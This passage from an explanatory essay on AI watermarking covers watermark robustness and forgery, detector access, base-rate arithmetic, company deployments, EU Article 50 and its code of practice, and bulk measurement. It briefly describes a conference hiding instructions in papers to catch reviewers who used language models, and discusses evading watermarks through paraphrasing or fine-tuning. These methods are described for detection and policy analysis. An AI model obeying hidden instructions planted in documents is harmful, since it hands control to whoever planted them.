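If someone changes what the picture shows, the two fingerprints should no longer match. The team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, proved that the design is sound if its components are. But attackers can make current fingerprinting models produce matching fingerprints for two different pictures, so the scheme isn't yet practical.

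### Open code and open detectors

"AI Watermarking 101" presents openness as a dilemma. Open code lets developers build on one another's ideas, and an open detector lets the public check content for a watermark, but both also help people who want to defeat the watermark. It says that hybrid approaches, open in some parts and closed in others, "directly address these issues", and gives Truepic and Imatag as examples.

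Truepic's hybrid approach works because its public library checks signed metadata, and a public key for checking signatures doesn't help anyone forge them. But metadata is also the easiest part to remove, and the watermark meant to survive its removal is closed. Imatag's hybrid approach is less convincing. Its detector's code is private, but the Hugging Face post says anyone can use Imatag's Space to detect its watermark, and the post's warning was about access to a detector, not to its code.

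Google has taken another approach with SynthID-Text, publishing the method while keeping its own keys secret. This is better than relying on secret code, and it lets outside researchers test the method, but they still can't easily test the version Google uses. Puccetti reports that no major text provider offered a user-friendly detector when he was writing, and that in August 2025 people had to join a waiting list for Google's. Fairoze and colleagues likewise found that only trusted users could add or detect the industry watermarks they knew of. Companies have mostly chosen secrecy, although the European code of practice now has rules on access to detectors.

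*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer hybrid that would give people detectors of limited scope. Software labels each output by subject or use, and a detection key works only on outputs with permitted labels. The organiser of a conference section could check papers in that section but could not use the key to find out which strangers use AI for medical questions. The team built a working prototype. The scheme limits the damage from a leaked or misused key, but a key holder can still misuse it within its scope. The mathematical guarantee of robustness covers only small changes to the content, so it doesn't ensure that the watermark survives paraphrasing.

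### Whether robustness is the main problem

Fernandez, Level and Furon argued in *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking* (2024) that the field is wrong to worry about robustness, which they consider "not truly problematic". They think the harder questions are how people should use and trust a detector's result and how different companies' systems can work together. Liu, Zhao and colleagues similarly argued in *Position* (2025) that companies won't adopt text watermarks widely until the watermarks suit the incentives of the people involved.

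Fernandez and colleagues seem right about images that undergo everyday edits, but not about text, since anyone can now ask a chatbot for a paraphrase. Their point about trust is stronger, and forgery makes it more pressing, because even a watermark that survives every edit is of little use if someone may have forged it to falsely implicate someone else.

A fragile watermark can still catch people who don't try to avoid it. Despite their theorem, Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks can make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, which fits Mitchell's view that few users could defeat one. The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, used a related trick, hiding instructions in submitted papers to expose reviewers who used language models against the rules. Huang and colleagues report that this found hundreds of violations, though the organisers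 knew that anyone aware of the trick could easily get around it. Nobody knows how many reviewers did, so the count is a minimum, and a low count the following year could mean either better behaviour or better evasion.

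## What a missing watermark means and what the rules now require

Even a watermark that survived every edit would only identify content that had one in the first place. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that half of a pool of 10,000 images is AI-made. AI companies have watermarked 60% of the AI-made images. The detector finds 95% of those watermarks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the human-made images. The results would be roughly as follows:

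| | Watermark found | No watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made (5,000) | 2,850 | 2,150 |
| Human-made (5,000) | 5 | 4,995 |

If the detector finds a watermark, the chance that the image is AI-made is 2,850 in 2,855, or about 99.8%. If it finds none, the chance is 2,150 in 7,145, or about 30%, down from 50% before the check.

A better detector would hardly change the second figure. Even if it found every watermark, 2,000 AI-made images would still test negative, and an image that tested negative would have a 29% chance of being AI-made. Raising the share of AI images with a watermark from 60% to 95% would lower that chance to about 9%.

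A positive result is less certain when AI images are rare. If only 1% of the pool were AI-made, the detector would flag 57 AI-made images and about 10 human-made ones, so about 85% of the flagged images would be AI-made.

The 60% is also an average over everyone who makes images, and someone who wants to deceive people will prefer a tool that adds no watermark. If only a tenth of deceptive fakes had a watermark, a negative result would lower the chance that an image is fake only from 50% to about 48%.

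### Who marks what

Until recently, few companies used invisible watermarks. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) identifies only three that had deployed them by September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI developed a text watermark but decided against using it. The company worried about false positives, stigma for non-native speakers with legitimate reasons to use AI, and how easily people could remove the watermark. It may also have worried about losing customers, since 30% of users in one survey said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output.

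OpenAI changed course in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May and to supported audio in July, and extended its marking to text in the EU in October. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reported that the text watermark, called textGrain, covers eligible output from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The main arrangements are now:

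| Company | Images, audio and video | Text | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID on most output | Anyone, for images, audio and video |
| OpenAI | SynthID on images and audio; signed metadata on images | textGrain in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide | Anyone, for images, audio and PDFs; researchers first, for text |
| Anthropic | Signed metadata on supported files | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | Anyone, for files; approved organisations, for text |
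| Nvidia and Kakao | SynthID | None reported | Anyone, through Google's detector |

Google opened its detector to the public on 6 October 2026, as Rijo reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026). The detector covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google tells users on its website that the tool "is not a general AI detector" and that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI. OpenAI also draws no conclusion when its checker finds neither a watermark nor metadata. Both companies are right to be cautious, given the arithmetic above.

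Coverage within these companies is wide. Google reported in May 2026 that it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. Anthropic lists 19 Claude models that watermark text, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg says users of the newest ones can't turn the watermark off.

Much AI-generated text still has no watermark. OpenAI added its watermark to comply with a European rule, so ChatGPT users in the United States get text without it. Detection is also weaker for text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages with a target of 1% false positives. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%. If the pool above held texts like these, an unedited text that tested negative would still have a 34% chance of being AI-made, and an edited one just under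 50%.

### Open-weight models

Watermarking by large companies does nothing about open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without the watermarking step. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, pressed this point in its comments on the second draft of the EU's code of practice. The first draft had asked developers who release open-weight models to build a watermark into the parameters during training. WITNESS wanted that measure back and proposed dividing the work among three groups:

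1. Developers build the watermark in when they train the model.
2. People who fine-tune the model, meaning those who train it further for a new purpose, preserve the watermark where they can.
3. Hosting platforms make sure that the models they distribute keep a watermark or gain one.

The last step would give Hugging Face a direct responsibility. WITNESS argued that without such a measure, output from commercial systems would be marked, but informal users of open models, including people who deliberately spread disinformation, would have no obligation at any point.

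WITNESS concedes that aggressive fine-tuning, or merging one model with another, can defeat current techniques, but argues that "imperfect friction is still friction". This is a good argument for casual users, who will mostly leave a model unmodified. It is much weaker for the disinformation actors WITNESS worries about most, because they have a reason to fine-tune the watermark away. They could also keep using an older model, since no rule can add a watermark to copies people have already downloaded.

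The proposal does not seem to be in the final code. IPTC's summary of the code lists no measure for open-weight models, and the proposal's old number, 1.3, is now used for a measure on optional extra information about a file's origin.

### What signed metadata and classifiers add

Signed metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, such as a file's signer and edit history. But it does little to identify AI-made files that never had a watermark, because the companies that attach metadata are mostly the same ones that add watermarks. In the pool of images, metadata might identify some of the 150 AI-made images whose watermark the detector missed, but it would identify few of the 2,000 that never had one.

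Missing metadata would be informative only if nearly all genuine content had it. Susser and colleagues point out that this would require people to sign human-made content too, and websites to preserve the signatures. Until then, treating an unsigned photograph as suspicious would mostly penalise people whose cameras and software don't sign anything.

Classifiers can examine content that was never watermarked, so they complement watermarks. "AI Watermarking 101" says that detecting AI text without access to the model is "currently impossible", which is too strong if taken literally. Classifiers need only the text, and platforms already rely on them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that the newsletter platform Substack had built in detection tools from Pangram, which sells a classifier.

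The defensible claim is that the operator of a watermark detector can often calculate how rarely human writing would trigger it by chance. A classifier looks for habits that some human writers share, so its error rate has to be measured by testing, and a rate measured on one group of writers may not hold for another group or for text from a newer model. Fábrega and colleagues describe classifiers as prone to false positives and easy to evade, but give no figures. They also note that OpenAI released a classifier and later withdrew it.

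A classifier's false positive rate matters more than the share of AI content it catches. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the AI-made images among the 7,145 without a detected watermark. If it wrongly flags 1% of the human-made images, about 3% of the images it flags will be human-made. At a false positive rate of 10%, more than a fifth will be. A school could defend using the classifier to decide which cases to look into at the lower rate, but hardly at the higher one.

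Companies that sell classifiers have a commercial interest in doubts about watermarks, so their criticisms need independent support.

### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. It also requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. According to DLA Piper, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

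The code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Barnes & Thornburg put the number of companies committed to it at roughly 190, and Information Age named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them. Three dates matter:

- **2 August 2026:** Article 50 took effect. New AI systems had to mark their output from launch, and deployers had to start disclosing.
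- **2 December 2026:** The transition period ended for generative AI systems that were already on the market before August.
- **2 February 2027:** Companies that signed the code must have a way to make their watermark detectors work together.

On 2 December, the duties began to apply to older systems. They already applied to newer ones, but BriefTea's short news item from that day, *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, gave the impression that they were new for everyone. As of 5 December, it is too early to tell how many providers of the older systems met the deadline.

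The code generally calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, but it allows a single layer for plain text, which has nowhere to put metadata. This is reasonable given the technical limits, but it leaves text with the least reliable watermark and no backup. Article 50 itself requires marking only as far as is technically feasible, so a provider could comply fully and still produce text that nobody can identify as AI-generated after it is paraphrased.

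The February deadline is meant to address the problem that each detector reads only its own watermark. According to IPTC, the code allows companies to either adopt a public standard that sends each query to the right detector or put a publicly readable signpost in the content that identifies which detector to use. Either solution would save a fact-checker from trying every company's tool in turn, but only for content from companies that have joined. A signpost would also be useful only if it survived editing as well as the watermark did.

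Access to detectors is also uneven. Under the code, detection should normally be free, and must always be for regulators, journalists, researchers and some others. But providers may restrict text detectors to verified experts, because the results are less reliable, particularly for short passages. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objected that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Google opened its detector the day after she published, which partly answers her objection for images but not for text. A student accused of using AI may still have no way to run the same check as the university.

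### Rules elsewhere

Many lawmakers have paid little attention to detection. Fábrega and colleagues analysed 49 US and EU policy documents from January 2022 to early January 2025, including 43 bills or laws, seven of which had been enacted. Fourteen documents required a hidden mark, but only two of those, both from California, mentioned a process for detecting it. Read literally, the other twelve would accept a watermark that nobody could detect. This count slightly understates what the EU's AI Act requires, because the Act says output must be detectable but doesn't specify a method.

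All the bills that put the duty on AI providers applied it to every output, but some outputs, such as a single vowel, are too short to hold a watermark. Seven bills banned removing marks, and only one, from Ohio, required intent to conceal that AI had made the content. Under the other six, someone might break the law by compressing a picture or testing whether a watermark is robust. The study predates the EU code, which covers detection in far more detail than these bills did.

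California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed information about origin in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. China requires both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text, images, video and audio.

### Origin, authorship and truth

A watermark can show that a model produced some words or pixels, but people usually want to know something else, such as whether a student did the work or whether a photographed event happened.

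CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, criticises text watermarks on the first count. It gives the example of an analyst who isn't a native English speaker, does a week of research and reasoning herself, and then has a chatbot polish her English. Because the final wording may be entirely the model's, an employer who runs a detector could conclude that she didn't write her own report. Recruiters and publishers could make the same mistake.

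CEPA goes too far in extending this criticism to simple grammar checks, since a few corrections usually leave too little of a watermark to detect. But the criticism is correct for heavy rewriting and translation, and better engineering can't fix the problem. The AI Act exempts AI tools that perform only standard editing, but Anthropic watermarks all the text its model generates, so a detector can flag work that the law doesn't require anyone to mark.

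Some works can't be clearly classified as human-written or AI-generated. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) discusses *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under an invented name. He later explained that he had mixed passages from ChatGPT and Claude into his own writing and that nobody could clearly say who wrote what. A detector might flag parts of such a book, or nothing if he had edited heavily enough, but neither result would describe how he wrote it. Germani and Spitale would rather have writers explain how they used AI, which is more informative but depends on the writers' honesty.

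Whether content is AI-generated is a separate question from whether it is true. An AI-generated chart can show accurate figures, and a genuine photograph with a false caption can mislead millions of people. The EU code states that disclosure tells people about artificial origin and doesn't guarantee trustworthiness. Germani and Spitale worry that labels will make people trust unlabelled content more than they should. The risk is real because, as the pool of images shows, an image without a watermark may still have a 30% chance of being AI-made.

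Origin matters a great deal for some kinds of content. If a recording of a politician's voice is synthetic, the politician probably never spoke those words, and the watermark exposes the deception. CEPA accepts that watermarks are useful here, and also for identifying fabricated photographs and cloned voices used to authorise bank transfers. These are also the cases in which the person responsible is most likely to avoid a watermark.

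### Measuring AI content in bulk

Susser and colleagues propose using watermarks to track overall AI use, much as public health officials test wastewater to learn how widely a disease has spread in a town without testing each resident. A music service could estimate how much of its catalogue is AI-made, or a university could estimate how much of its students' writing is, without accusing any individual. A university that found heavy AI use might change how it assesses students instead of punishing the few whom a detector caught.

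This avoids much of the harm that concerns CEPA. It also makes weak watermarks useful, because errors that are serious for one student matter less in a total if their rates are known. The detector would flag about 28.6% of the images in the pool, and correcting for its known error rates gives 30%, the true share with a watermark. Removing watermarks from enough content to distort such a total would be much harder than removing one.

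But half of the pool is AI-made. To get from 30% to 50%, someone would have to know that only 60% of AI images have a watermark, and a detector can't measure that. Susser and colleagues acknowledge that unwatermarked content leaves blind spots. A watermark count is therefore a minimum for the amount of AI content, and it could rise simply because another company started watermarking.

Editing creates a further difficulty for text, because it changes the detection rate. Susser and colleagues say that watermark detection, unlike wastewater testing, is largely calibrated by design, because the same system places the watermark and looks for it. That holds only for unedited text. Suppose OpenAI's detector flagged 8% of a university's essays. If no student had edited the AI's text, about 9% of the essays would originally have had the watermark. If every student who used AI had changed a quarter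 of the words, the figure would be about 44%. The university would need a separate estimate of how much students edit to choose between those figures. It also couldn't tell whether an increase came from more ghostwriting or from more students asking AI for help with their English.

Comparisons over time are more promising if coverage and editing habits stay fairly stable. They also require a large sample of content and permission to check it. A streaming service has the sample, but Google bans automated bulk checks on its public detector, so an outside researcher measuring AI content across the web would need a separate arrangement with Google.
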